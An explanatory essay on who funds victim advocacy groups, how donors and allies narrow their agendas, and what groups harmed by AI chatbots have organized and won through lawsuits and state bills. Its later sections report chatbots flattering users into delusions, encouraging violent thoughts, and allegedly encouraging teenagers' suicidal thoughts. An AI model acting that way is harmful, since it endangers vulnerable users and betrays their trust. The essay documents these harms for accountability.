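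## Who pays for victim groups, and does the money change them?

A victim group needs money to hire its own engineers or run independent tests, and the companies it watches are often the richest potential donors. Researchers have measured this problem best among patient advocacy groups, which represent people with a particular disease and often take money from companies that sell treatments for it. Although most of their members are suffering from an illness rather than from something a company did, these groups also have to decide whether to criticize a donor when its drug turns out to be dangerous or too expensive.

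### How common is company money?

*Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined 104 national US groups with annual revenue of at least $7.5 million, using tax filings, annual reports and websites reviewed in the first half of 2016. At least 83 percent of the groups took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. The true share may be higher, because 13 of the 18 groups that reported no such money gave no information about their donors. Only one group said outright that it refused industry support. Thirty-six percent of the groups had a current industry executive on the board.

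Smaller groups take company money too. A team led by the bioethicist Susannah Rose surveyed the leaders of 439 groups, chosen at random from 7,865 across the US, and 289 replied. Policy & Medicine reproduces the results. Of the 245 groups with funding data, 67 percent had received money from companies. The amounts were mostly modest. The median group had revenue of about $299,000, and groups that took company money received a median of $50,000 from companies. But 19 of 160 groups, or 12 percent, got more than half their funding from companies.

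The 67 and 83 percent figures are not directly comparable, because Rose's team counted money from any for-profit company, while McCoy and colleagues counted only money from medical companies. *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri, Parker and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 26 studies, mostly from the US and Europe. Estimates of the share of groups with drug or device company funding ranged from 20 to 83 percent, and the studies differed so much that the reviewers did not average them.

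How much a group depends on the money matters more than whether it takes any. Myeloma Canada reported getting 36 percent of its budget from drug companies, while Cystic Fibrosis Canada reported 2 percent or less, according to Lexchin's *Association between commercial funding of Canadian patient groups and their views* (2019). If those donors left, Myeloma Canada would have to cut staff or services, while Cystic Fibrosis Canada could afford the loss. Drug companies also give much of their money to a few groups. In Poland, they reported paying €13.7 million to 273 patient groups between 2012 and 2020, and ten groups received 46 percent of it, according to Makowska, Mulinari and Ozieranski's *Pharmaceutical Industry Payments to Patient Organizations in Poland* (2024).

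### How much do groups disclose?

Outsiders usually cannot tell how dependent a group is on its donors. Among the 104 large US groups, 88 percent published donors' names, but only 57 percent published amounts, and 5 percent published exact amounts. The rest of the 57 percent gave ranges, many with no upper limit, such as "more than $1 million". Only 12 percent of the groups published a policy for handling conflicts between their mission and their corporate donors.

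Groups disclose more about their funding when someone requires it. Fabbri and colleagues combined four studies published between 2008 and 2012 and calculated that 27 percent of company-funded groups revealed this funding on their websites. At advisory meetings of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 20 of 22 speakers with financial ties disclosed them. In submissions to another federal health agency about an opioid guideline, none of nine company-funded groups disclosed their funding. Fabbri and colleagues attribute the difference to the agencies' rules. Canada does not require companies or patient groups to report payments, and *Information About Canadian Patient Groups' Conflicts of Interest and Industry Funding* (Lexchin, 2025) found that the three available sources of information were incomplete and inconsistent.

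A disclosure rule can also miss an important relationship. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings of FDA drug committees between 2013 and 2022. Most committee members are scientists, but one person usually represents patients and another represents consumers. At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in a group that received drug company money that year. At 11 percent, the donor was the company whose drug the committee was judging.

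Representatives often did not mention these groups at the meeting. The FDA focuses on members' personal financial ties to industry, and the section that would cover a group's donors takes up about 2 percent of its form. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties changed anyone's vote.

### Do funded groups take different positions?

Fabbri and colleagues found only four studies that examined whether groups' positions or public information matched their donors' interests. Three of these compared company-funded groups with other groups.

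| Subject | Company-funded groups | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| **A larger role for drug companies in informing European patients** | 6 of 6 in favor | 0 of 5 in favor |
| **A US guideline to reduce harm from opioids** | 4 of 9 in favor | 15 of 17 in favor |
| **Possible harms of breast screening mentioned on websites, out of 17** | 3.7 on average | 10 on average |

The gaps are wide, but Fabbri and colleagues rated this evidence as very low quality because so few groups took part. The difference on breast screening was not statistically significant. In the European survey, the two kinds of group differed little on two related questions about advertising.

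The fourth study found that 75 percent of the groups opposing a plan to cut US drug costs had received industry money. This proves little, because industry money is so common among US patient groups that a random sample of them might have produced a similar figure.

Lexchin's 2019 study offers the best evidence that funded groups and companies may simply want the same things, since patients want treatments whoever funds their group. Canadian patient groups advise on which drugs public insurance should cover. Two physicians, who did not know who funded each group, judged whether 268 of these submissions were positive about the drug. They rated 88 percent as positive when the drug's maker was a donor, and 96 percent when the group had no company funding.

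However, only 23 of those submissions came from groups without company funding, and nearly all groups were positive, so the study had little chance of detecting influence. Patients and a new drug's manufacturer are also most likely to agree about access to the drug. The studies that Fabbri and colleagues reviewed dealt with prices, side effects and advertising, subjects on which their interests diverge.

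The timing of donations provides stronger evidence. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched gifts from the foundations of large US companies with comments on proposed federal rules by companies and nonprofits of all kinds. In the year after a donation, a nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on a rule its donor had also commented on, and its comments were closer in content to the donor's than at other times. The study compared each pair of company and nonprofit with the same pair in other years, so long-standing agreement between them cannot explain the pattern.

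A nonprofit might change its comments to please a donor. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, the association stopped calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and described the evidence as "unclear". Or a company might give money just when a nonprofit happens to agree with it. Bertrand and colleagues doubt that companies can time their donations that precisely, but they can't rule it out.

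Company money affects oversight even if it goes only to groups that already agree with the company. Those groups can hire staff and attend hearings, while equally sincere critics may be unable to afford either. Officials then hear from several groups that seem independent, without knowing that one company funded some of them. Bertrand and colleagues found that agencies' explanations of their final rules were more similar to a company's comments when a nonprofit the company had recently funded also commented.

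The research therefore shows that company money often goes with friendlier advocacy, but not how often it changes a group's views. Surveying the groups does not answer that question either. About 8 percent of leaders in Rose's survey felt pressure to conform to corporate donors' interests, according to Cleveland Clinic (2017), where Rose worked. But leaders may be reluctant to admit such pressure, and donors do not need to pressure groups that already agree with them.

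### STOP Foodborne Illness and the food companies

Parents of victims founded STOP Foodborne Illness after the 1993 *E. coli* outbreak in hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box. MDWiki's *STOP Foodborne Illness* describes it as a grassroots group that grew out of their grief and anger. Nancy Donley, who later became its president, lost her only child, six-year-old Alex, to contaminated ground beef in 1993.

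Donley advised regulators and toured meat plants. At one plant she got to know Eldon and Regina Roth, the owners of Beef Products Inc., and they cried together over Alex's death. In Food Safety News' *In Defense of Food Safety Leadership*, she wrote that the company had "generously supported STOP" ever since and had never asked for anything in return. She said she remained skeptical of meat companies in general, but she made an exception for this one.

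Beef Products treated beef trimmings with small amounts of ammonia to kill bacteria, and critics called the result "pink slime". In March 2012, after major supermarkets had dropped the product, Donley joined three governors at a press conference to defend the company. She called its safety record "unchallengeable". Food Safety News' *Governors Help BPI Wash Ammoniated Beef of 'Pink Slime' Image* reported that STOP's financial disclosures listed anonymous gifts of $500,000 in 2009 and $250,000 in 2010. Radio Iowa reported that a television journalist asked Donley why she had removed from STOP's website the information that Beef Products had given the $250,000. She insisted that neither she nor STOP could be bought.

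Donley may well have been right about the beef. Marion Nestle, a nutrition professor and critic of the food industry, was willing to accept that it was safe, but she asked whether the company's defenders believed what they were saying or were responding to its generosity. No outsider could answer this, so the donations weakened Donley's testimony even if they had not influenced it. Her friendship with the owners probably mattered as much as the money, since their sympathy for her loss had led her to trust them.

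STOP later made cooperation with companies a formal program, the Alliance to Stop Foodborne Illness. It started in 2018 with ten companies and had 25 industry partners by December 2025, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Five Companies Including Amazon, Yum! Brands Join Alliance to Stop Foodborne Illness* (2025). The partners include Walmart, Cargill, JBS and the Meat Institute, a trade association. Empirical Foods, formerly Beef Products, is also a member.

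Through the alliance, STOP can influence how food companies train their staff and think about safety. The alliance's working groups have made a 40-part series of training videos, worked on clearer recall notices, run webinars with the FDA, and produced a free toolkit that more than 600 businesses in 97 countries have used. IAFP's *Building Food Safety Culture* (2026), a presentation for food safety professionals, puts the toolkit's registered users at over 2,000. A group that only campaigned against these companies could hardly have reached so many of their employees. But these figures measure activity, not whether fewer people became ill or whether a member company gave up a dangerous practice because STOP objected.

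STOP still criticizes policies that suit the industry. In April 2025 the US Department of Agriculture withdrew a plan to reduce *Salmonella* in poultry. The chicken industry's trade group welcomed the decision, but food safety advocates condemned it, CBS News reported. STOP's chief executive, Sandra Eskin, said it showed that the government did not care about people who got sick. Her criticism is evidence of STOP's independence, but she had helped to draft the plan as a government official, and she directed her criticism at the government. Criticizing a member of the alliance by name would take more independence.

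STOP is also small compared with its partners. STOP Foodborne Illness' *2023 Tax Return 990* (2024) shows income of about $891,000, roughly $71,000 less than STOP spent. ProPublica's *Stop Foodborne Illness Inc* shows revenue rising to $2.09 million the next year. Neither total separates food companies' money from other income, so we can't tell from them whether STOP could afford to lose the alliance.

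### Members, foundations, governments and lawyers

A group can refuse company money, but each alternative has its own risks.

Small gifts from many members keep a group from depending on any single donor, but they are expensive to collect, as MADD's critics complained in 1985. A group that relies on mass appeals also needs to keep its donors worried, so it will find it awkward to tell them that a company has improved, even when good oversight requires it.

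Foundations can pay for years of routine monitoring that would not interest most small donors. But if a foundation changes its priorities, the group may have to follow or shrink. Foundation money is also not always independent of AI developers. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, is one of the funders of Common Sense Media's testing institute.

Government grants can disappear after an election or a budget cut. Lexchin notes that Canadian patient groups had to look for new income after the federal government reduced their funding in the mid-1990s, and many now receive money from drug companies. A grant can also discourage a group from criticizing the agency that funds it. MADD took an early grant from NHTSA, a regulator it later had to press for action.

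Lawyers who work for a share of the award can finance a case that no victim group could afford, and can use the courts to demand a company's internal documents. But the case may leave little money for the victims, as it did for the subpostmasters, and may end with the best-informed critics promising to keep quiet.

A company would pay for that promise to avoid further lawsuits. Suppose, using invented figures, that a family's claim is worth $5 million, and that the evidence they have obtained would cost the company another $10 million in lawsuits by other people if it became public. The company would rather pay the family $8 million for a confidential settlement than $5 million for a public one. A lawyer who takes a third would earn about $2.7 million instead of $1.7 million. If the family refused confidentiality to help people they have never met, they would give up $2 million, their share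 of the extra $3 million.

Olson's theory predicts that most families would take the money. Nobody in the example has acted corruptly, since the family may need the money and its lawyer has a duty to put the client's interests before the public's. But a parent who has read a developer's internal messages knows more about the company than almost any other outsider, and a settlement can stop her from telling a legislature or another family what she learned. A group led entirely by plaintiffs could lose several of its strongest witnesses this way, even as its funds grow.

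### What AI victim groups live on

The Human Line Project, the support group for people with delusions fed by chatbots, has avoided taking company money by relying on its founder, Etienne Brisson. He told The Hustle in 2026 that the proceeds of his earlier businesses could keep it going for about another year and a half. After that, the group will need another source of income. Brisson hopes to form partnerships with universities and publish educational tools, which might attract funding from foundations or public grants.

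The group is also closely involved in litigation. Brisson said his first reaction to his uncle's delusion was that this would be "the next mass tort", meaning a wave of lawsuits over the same product. He works with the Tech Justice Law Project, which has sued OpenAI on behalf of several users, including Allan Brooks, the Human Line Project's first employee, who runs its community. The lawsuit could give Brooks evidence that the group could never get by asking. But if he settled on confidential terms, he might no longer be free to discuss the product that harmed him.

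Other families have set up charities, including the Adam Raine Foundation, named after a teenager whose family says an AI system coached him in his suicide. The foundation educates parents and teenagers about AI companions, seeks to change how AI systems act as friends or mentors, and gives financial support to lower-income families who have lost a teenager to suicide. It describes itself as a nonprofit on its website, but the home page gives no figures for income or donors. A new family charity may have little to report, but publishing such figures early would be much easier than explaining a large gift later, as Donley had to.

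AI developers already help pay for research on the harms that concern these groups. In April 2026 Stanford University published a study of 19 people's conversations with chatbots. The Human Line Project helped conduct the study, and OpenAI and Google helped fund it. The researchers found that the chatbots encouraged users' grandiose ideas and used affectionate language with them. The companies' money evidently did not prevent an unfavorable result, though one study cannot show whether such funding affects which questions researchers choose.

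On November 12, 2026, OpenAI announced $2 million for a research network on AI and children's safety. The money will support tools for measuring AI's risks and benefits for children. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, the teams will control their own conclusions, and the findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. These protections are better than those most patient groups have described publicly, and they address the danger that a sponsor will bury a result it dislikes. But the announcement does not promise researchers another grant if their findings embarrass OpenAI.

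The $2 million grant goes to researchers rather than victim groups, but it is nearly seven times the median annual revenue in Rose's survey, so a developer could transform a small group's finances with a fraction of that sum. The Human Line Project may be looking for money by late 2027 or early 2028. The same publication terms would not fully protect it, because a victim group also needs to be free to sue its donor, support laws the donor opposes and warn users away from the donor's product. A developer that dislikes those activities can give its money to a more agreeable organization without asking the group to stop. Drug companies may already choose which patient groups to fund in this way.

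## Why do their agendas narrow, and what is lost?

A victim group's agenda narrows when the group drops aims that funders, lawmakers or the press don't readily accept. Donors can change which injuries a group works on, even if it remains as critical as before, and so can allies and public sympathy. Narrowing weakens oversight because a group that stops campaigning about an injury will probably stop looking for it too.

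### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) mainly fought lynching and mob violence in its early decades. It got an anti-lynching bill through the House of Representatives, although the bill died in the Senate. In 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court held that a trial dominated by a mob is unfair. But its most famous victory is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis (2019) argues that a donor caused this shift from mob violence to education, which she calls "movement capture".

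The donor was the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Charles Garland, who thought inherited wealth unjust, had given it about $1 million and told its directors not to use grants to control anyone's policy. In May 1929 the directors decided to stop accepting applications and fund only projects that board members or their committees sponsored.

Francis coded the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 by subject. Racial violence got the most attention every year until 1931, and then attention to education rose sharply. The Fund's plans had already moved in that direction. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the only Black member of the Fund's board, gave it five recommendations, with work against lynching first and fairer school funding last. A 1929 plan for about $300,000 set aside $10,000 for lynching, the smallest item in the budget. The $100,000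 plan that the board approved in 1930 covered schools, railroad cars, juries and housing, but not racial violence.

Letters from that spring show that the Fund was in charge. Morris Ernst, the Fund's treasurer, scolded Walter White of the NAACP for taking too long over the proposal. White replied that if Ernst would say specifically what he wanted, "I will give you what you want." When White sent a draft, he added that he had "no pride of authorship". The NAACP could hardly refuse, since no foundation or donor of $1,000 or more had supported it before the Fund did.

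The legal historian John Fabian Witt reads the same history differently. In *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (2022), he points out that Black leaders had their own reasons for working on schools. W.E.B. Du Bois had asked the Fund to pay for a study of unequal schooling in the South, and Johnson had argued that better schools would help Black workers take their place in industry. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (2025), Witt adds that the lawsuits were meant to make it easier to organize Black workers, partly by giving them legal protection from violence.

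The Fund was also divided about the lawsuits. Its dominant figure, Roger Baldwin, opposed the 1930 grant, which passed by one vote. Witt once suggested that the NAACP took over the Fund's agenda, but now describes what happened as "mutual remaking" (Witt, 2025, *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*).

White's letters don't sound like those of an equal partner, so Francis is probably right about how the proposal took shape. But the Fund's money can't explain why the NAACP kept working on schools for another 24 years, because after the Wall Street crash the Fund paid barely $30,000 of the promised $100,000. Witt's reasons explain this better. A donor may only need to pay for the start of a campaign, because a group that has hired lawyers and won cases on one subject has its own reasons to continue. When its founder's money runs out, the Human Line Project could have to decide whether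 to accept a foundation's offer to pay for work on teenagers but not on adults with delusions.

### The prison guards' victim group

In 1979 a man murdered Harriet Salarno's daughter Catina. Salarno went on to lead support groups for victims' families and to lobby California's legislators, without much success. At the murderer's parole hearing in 1990, she met Don Novey, the president of the state prison guards' union. Joshua Page, a sociologist who has written a book about the union, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Crime Victims United of California* (2011) that the union then paid to set up Crime Victims United of California, with Salarno in charge, and gave it office space, lobbyists and lawyers.

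The union wanted better pay, no private prisons and tougher sentencing laws. The new group also supported long mandatory sentences. In 2005 the union paid for a television advertisement in which Salarno told Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger that his parole reforms had let victims down. Page argues that few politicians dared to oppose a woman whose daughter had been murdered, especially when she had money to spend on elections.

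Some other victims' groups in California thought harsh punishment created more suffering without helping victims. They favored restorative justice, in which offenders take responsibility for the harm they caused, and programs that prepare prisoners for a life without crime. But journalists and politicians treated Crime Victims United as the main representative of the state's victims.

Page does not show that the union changed Salarno's mind, and she may have wanted long sentences before she met Novey. If so, the union narrowed the movement by making one part of it much more prominent than the rest. Crime Victims United did not simply repeat the union's positions. California Corrections Crisis (2011), a blog on the state's prisons, reported that the union had begun to speak out against overcrowding. When the Supreme Court ordered the state to reduce overcrowding that year, one of the group's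 board members called the decision "a disaster". Either the group had views of its own, or it could say things that the union no longer wanted to say itself.

Crime Victims United did not depend on criminals, so checking whether it took money from those who harmed its members would have missed the influence that mattered. An AI victim group could likewise refuse all money from developers and still rely on an ally that profits from one remedy, such as a company that sells age checks.

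### The ideal victim

Even a group with no sponsor has to attract public sympathy, and some victims get far more of it than others. Christie (1986), *Ideal Victim*, describes the kind who gets the most. The example is a little old lady walking home at midday after caring for her sick sister. A big man hits her on the head, grabs her purse and spends the money on drugs. A young man hit by an acquaintance in a bar would get less sympathy, even if he was hurt more badly.

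Christie asked whom society most readily grants "the complete and legitimate status of being a victim" (quoted in Longstaff 2025). Norgaard and Roebuck write in *Victimology* that it helps, among other things, if the victim seems weak, was doing something respectable and was not to blame. When researchers later asked members of the public to describe legitimate victims, the answers closely matched Christie's account.

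Christie added the political condition that victims need enough power to make themselves heard but must "be weak enough not to become a threat to other important interests" (quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Nils Christie's 'Ideal Victim' applied*, 2015). MADD's early campaign met this condition because it blamed drunk drivers and mostly left companies that sold alcohol alone.

A 14-year-old who dies after months of talking to a chatbot is close to Christie's ideal victim, with a rich company as the powerful offender. An adult who comes to believe a chatbot's flattery fits less well, because people may ask why he trusted a machine or whether he was already ill. A job applicant rejected by software cannot easily prove she would have got the job, and she may not know software was involved. A man whom face recognition wrongly links to a crime first appears in public as a suspect. Helping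 the last two would also require limits on employers and the police, who are more numerous and often better liked than chatbot companies.

### Whom do the chatbot bills protect?

American state legislatures have taken up chatbots unusually quickly. In March, *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. By November, the think tank's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 bills in 37 states.

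The March analysis calls youth safety "a central focus" of the bills and finds that they closely follow the complaints in recent lawsuits. Parents had brought most of the 13 lawsuits filed by then, on behalf of children who had killed or harmed themselves, or tried to. The families who were able to sue thus helped decide what legislators worked on.

*Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a list by the consumer group Public Citizen, labels each state bill by what it would do. It had 88 entries in June 2026.

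| What the bill would do | Entries |
|---|---|
| **Protect minors from harmful chatbots or keep minors away from them** | 68 |
| **Require a child safety plan** | 4 |
| **Suspend sales of toys with companion chatbots** | 4 |
| **Protect data privacy** | 6 |
| **Protect users of all ages from serious harm** | 3 |
| **Set rules on liability, loyalty to users or manipulative training** | 3 |

By this count, 76 of the 88 entries, or 86 percent, are about children. That share overstates the imbalance, because Public Citizen made the list to track child protection and would have had little reason to include bills that don't concern children.

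Many of these bills also cover adults. In August, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted chatbot laws, some from the year before. Fourteen of them require chatbots to tell users of any age that they are not human, and eight of those add special reminders for minors. Public Citizen labels several of these laws as protections for minors.

Still, a reminder that a chatbot is not human may do little for an adult who already knows this but believes what it tells him. His problem is more likely to be sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Of the 16 laws, Gluck and Fryc mark only Washington's as addressing sycophancy, and Public Citizen describes that law as protecting minors from manipulative features. A Virginia bill to limit emotional dependence among users of all ages passed the state senate, but legislators put off further work on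 it until 2027.

The most common safeguard also reflects the cases that inspired it. Almost every bill advancing in 2026 would require companies to look for signs of harm and respond, often by offering a suicide hotline when a user mentions self-harm. A man who thinks he has made a great mathematical discovery may be delighted with his chatbot and never say anything that would trigger such a response. Rules written for the Human Line Project's members would probably have to make companies look for different signs, such as days of nearly unbroken conversation about one grand idea.

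Chatbot bills do not help a rejected job applicant or a man misidentified by face recognition, since neither was using a chatbot. AI lawmaking is much broader than the families' campaigns, though, so legislators have not necessarily ignored these people. Only five states passed laws specifically about chatbots in 2025, a small share of the AI laws enacted that year. But job applicants and misidentified suspects may lack a group of injured people who will come back each year to ask whether the laws work.

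### What a narrow demand can win

The NAACP's school campaign is also a good argument for narrowing. In 1934 its new lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, had $10,000 to fight discrimination in schools and transportation. He thought this was too little for two national campaigns and called for a "concentration of effort" on schools. Twenty years later the Supreme Court decided *Brown*. If the NAACP had divided the money among all the injustices it opposed, it might not have won anything comparable.

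A simple demand can also be easier to enforce. Nathan Margold, the lawyer who drew up the NAACP's strategy in 1931, advised against suing for equal school funding. Witt explains that each school district would have needed its own costly trial, and that officials could have started cheating again as soon as the lawyers left. Margold thought a ban on compulsory segregation would make it harder for a district to spend more on white children, because they would no longer have schools to themselves.

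The first chatbot laws were also narrow. California's and New York's mainly required companies to tell users they were talking to a machine and to respond to talk of suicide. Other states copied their definitions, and bills in 2026 went further by limiting features that keep users talking and companies' use of conversations. A group that had demanded all of these measures in 2025 might not have won any of them.

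But these later bills added new remedies more readily than they covered new kinds of victims. A precedent about teenagers and chatbots makes it easier to pass another law on the same subject, but does much less for someone rejected by hiring software. Similarly, Francis says the NAACP moved away from racial violence and criminal justice and concentrated on education for the rest of the century.

A victory can also harm people whom the campaign was supposed to help. Witt cites estimates that nearly 40,000 Black teachers and 2,250 Black principals lost their positions because of desegregation in the 25 years after *Brown*. The officials who removed them are to blame, but campaigners might have seen the danger earlier if they had given teachers' jobs as much attention as pupils' school places.

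Narrowing is therefore easiest to defend as a first step. A group uses its limited money well when it wins a rule for teenagers and then turns to adults, but if it spends the next ten years on more rules for teenagers, it has in effect decided to leave the other injuries to someone else.

### When protection becomes a burden

Civil liberties groups object that a law written for one kind of victim also binds many people unlike that victim. The federal CHATBOT Act, sponsored by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, had passed a Senate committee by August 2026. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026), a writer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, accepts that Congress should examine how minors use AI but calls the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate" on how teenagers get access to AI.

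This objection is serious because teenagers and their parents do not always want the same thing, or deserve the same trust. A 17-year-old whose father beats her may want advice that he cannot see, and a rule that gives parents more control would put her at greater risk. Adults can lose privacy too, since a company that must identify minors may have to check everyone's age. Some laws, including Georgia's new one, call for age checks. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that bills requiring repeated disclosures, or reports on what users say about suicide, may raise free speech problems under the First Amendment.

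The best argument for such a bill is that leaving the choice to families favors parents who know what a companion chatbot can do and have time to supervise their children. Other parents may learn of the danger only after something has gone wrong, and a common rule protects their children too. That is a good reason for strong default protections, but a weaker one for rules that give every parent the same access to a teenager's conversations.

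Lawmakers could let parents switch some protections off, which would meet part of the EFF's complaint. Public Citizen lists 12 state bills with protections that a parent's consent could override. None of the 12 had become law by June 2026, although more than half of all the bills on its list had also failed. But this compromise leaves the choice with the parent, so it would not help the 17-year-old with a violent father. She is also unlikely to join a group of bereaved parents, so they will probably need someone outside the group to tell them how their law has harmed her.

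## What have people harmed by AI organized and won so far?

The campaign over chatbots grew out of an older one against social media. Julianna Arnold and other bereaved parents were already lobbying Congress when Megan Garcia told them about her son. Their main bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, would have forced social media companies to design less addictive and less harmful platforms, but it stalled after failing in the House. When parents went to Washington in December 2025, staff for John Thune, the Senate majority leader, would not say whether he supported them, and other lawmakers refused to meet them, according to The Star.

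### Social media parents and the courts

Social media companies have lost more in court than in Congress. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said their platforms had addicted her as a child. Both companies disputed the verdict. In August, Meta settled with state attorneys general. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) calls the settlement a landmark.

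The parents supported these cases, but lawyers for K.G.M. and for the states won them. Parents who slept outside the courthouse gave reporters a story about bereaved families alongside the testimony. That may have made officials more willing to sue, but nobody has measured the effect, and the Kids Online Safety Act still did not get through the House.

The older movement's help to families harmed by AI is easier to trace, because the two groups share lawyers. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm founded in 2021 to sue social media companies, treats a harmful platform as a defective product. The firm and Tech Justice Law jointly brought Garcia's case. Garcia, an attorney, started the Blessed Mother Family Foundation to warn others about chatbots. She and other parents of children harmed by AI therefore began with a legal strategy and experienced allies, which the social media parents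 had taken years to acquire.

### How the Human Line Project collects cases

The Human Line Project began with Etienne Brisson's search for families like his own. In March 2025 one of Brisson's relatives became convinced that his ChatGPT companion was sentient, and police took him to a psychiatric hospital. According to *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025), Brisson wrote two questionnaires and sent them to more than 100 people who had posted about similar experiences, mostly on Reddit. He received about ten replies in the first week, six of which described a hospitalization or a death.

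Staff and volunteers still search online forums for cases, and ask whether the person has lost a job, gone to hospital or come to believe that the chatbot is alive. Other people find the group through the press. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes a New York man who was trying to free ChatGPT from OpenAI when he read a newspaper article about Allan Brooks and recognized himself. According to Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, moderators now interview newcomers by video before admitting them, because some early arrivals still argued that their delusions were real.

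The group had documented more than 240 cases by November 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading* cites a BBC figure of 414 cases from 31 countries by May 2026. These totals don't measure how common the harm is, because the group looks for people who have been hurt and doesn't know how many it has missed. The count could be growing because more people are getting hurt, or only because more people have heard of the group.

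Other figures have a known denominator, but they measure different things.

| Figure | Counted among | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **6 hospitalizations or deaths in about 10 replies** | People who had posted about AI delusions and chose to answer | How often chatbot use ends this way |
| **414 cases** | No known total | How many people never contacted the group |
| **0.07% with possible signs of mania or psychosis** | Weekly ChatGPT users, by OpenAI's estimate | Whether ChatGPT caused or worsened the signs |
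| **28 patients whose psychotic symptoms a chatbot appeared to worsen** | 215,712 mental health patients at one US medical center | Cases in which nobody asked about chatbots |

OpenAI's percentage would mean about 560,000 people a week if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Many of them might have been ill without ChatGPT. The 28 cases come from records at Vanderbilt University's medical center between December 2022 and April 2026. Lee (2026) notes in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean explainer, that this count may be too low because a record mentions chatbots only if the subject came up. In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot seemed to amplify distorted ideas the patient already had, and in three it seemed to set off symptoms in someone who had none. Dolan (2026) reports in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* that 61 percent of the cases involved a first episode of psychosis, so doctors treating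 such patients have a good reason to ask about chatbots.

The Human Line Project's files are more useful for learning what happens during a delusion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study the group assisted, covered 391,562 messages from 19 users. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed with the researchers' own about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. But the study included only logs that showed delusions, so the 80 percent figure can't be applied to ordinary conversations.

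The group has also helped injured people find lawyers. It referred Brooks and others to Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, and in November 2025 Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. Some of these plaintiffs might have found a lawyer without the group, but Brooks reached Jain through a questionnaire that Brisson had sent him on Reddit.

### Garcia's case ends in a settlement

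Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024, eight months after Sewell died. She also sued Google, which had invested heavily in the company. She alleged that the chatbot had held sexual conversations with her son and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes the companies' defenses. Character.AI invoked the First Amendment and compared the case to one in which parents had blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. Google said it never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's technology.

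In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's main claims proceed, including product liability and wrongful death, and said she was not prepared to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech. This was an important win for later plaintiffs, because a company that could claim every chatbot reply as protected speech might get such cases dismissed before it had to produce any evidence. But Conway did not decide whether Garcia's allegations were true, and other judges do not have to follow her ruling.

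The companies settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, before a trial could test the allegations. Character.AI told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the agreement covered all claims by families over alleged injuries to minors (*‘Social media on steroids’*, 2026). Unlike the British subpostmasters, these families settled before any court had decided whether the product was defective.

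At least one parent who settled can evidently still describe what happened to her child. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died by suicide in 2023, told NPR in September that Character.AI's chatbots had subjected Juliana to "extreme sexual abuse" (*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, 2026). She has also taken her story to Colorado lawmakers. It is unknown whether parents who settled could reveal anything they learned from the company's files.

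### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and offered to help write a suicide note. OpenAI denied causing his death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its rules by getting around its safeguards.

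In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets one judge settle questions the cases share, such as which internal documents OpenAI must hand over. A family that couldn't afford to litigate those questions alone benefits from the other plaintiffs' lawyers, but has to wait while more cases join.

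At a July hearing, plaintiffs' lawyers said the roughly two dozen claims over ChatGPT could soon grow to 50 or more. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. In October, Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more lawsuits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after philosophical conversations that allegedly convinced him that life was suffering. Tech Justice Law (2026) expected the new cases to join the coordinated proceeding, where the Raines' case was still awaiting trial.

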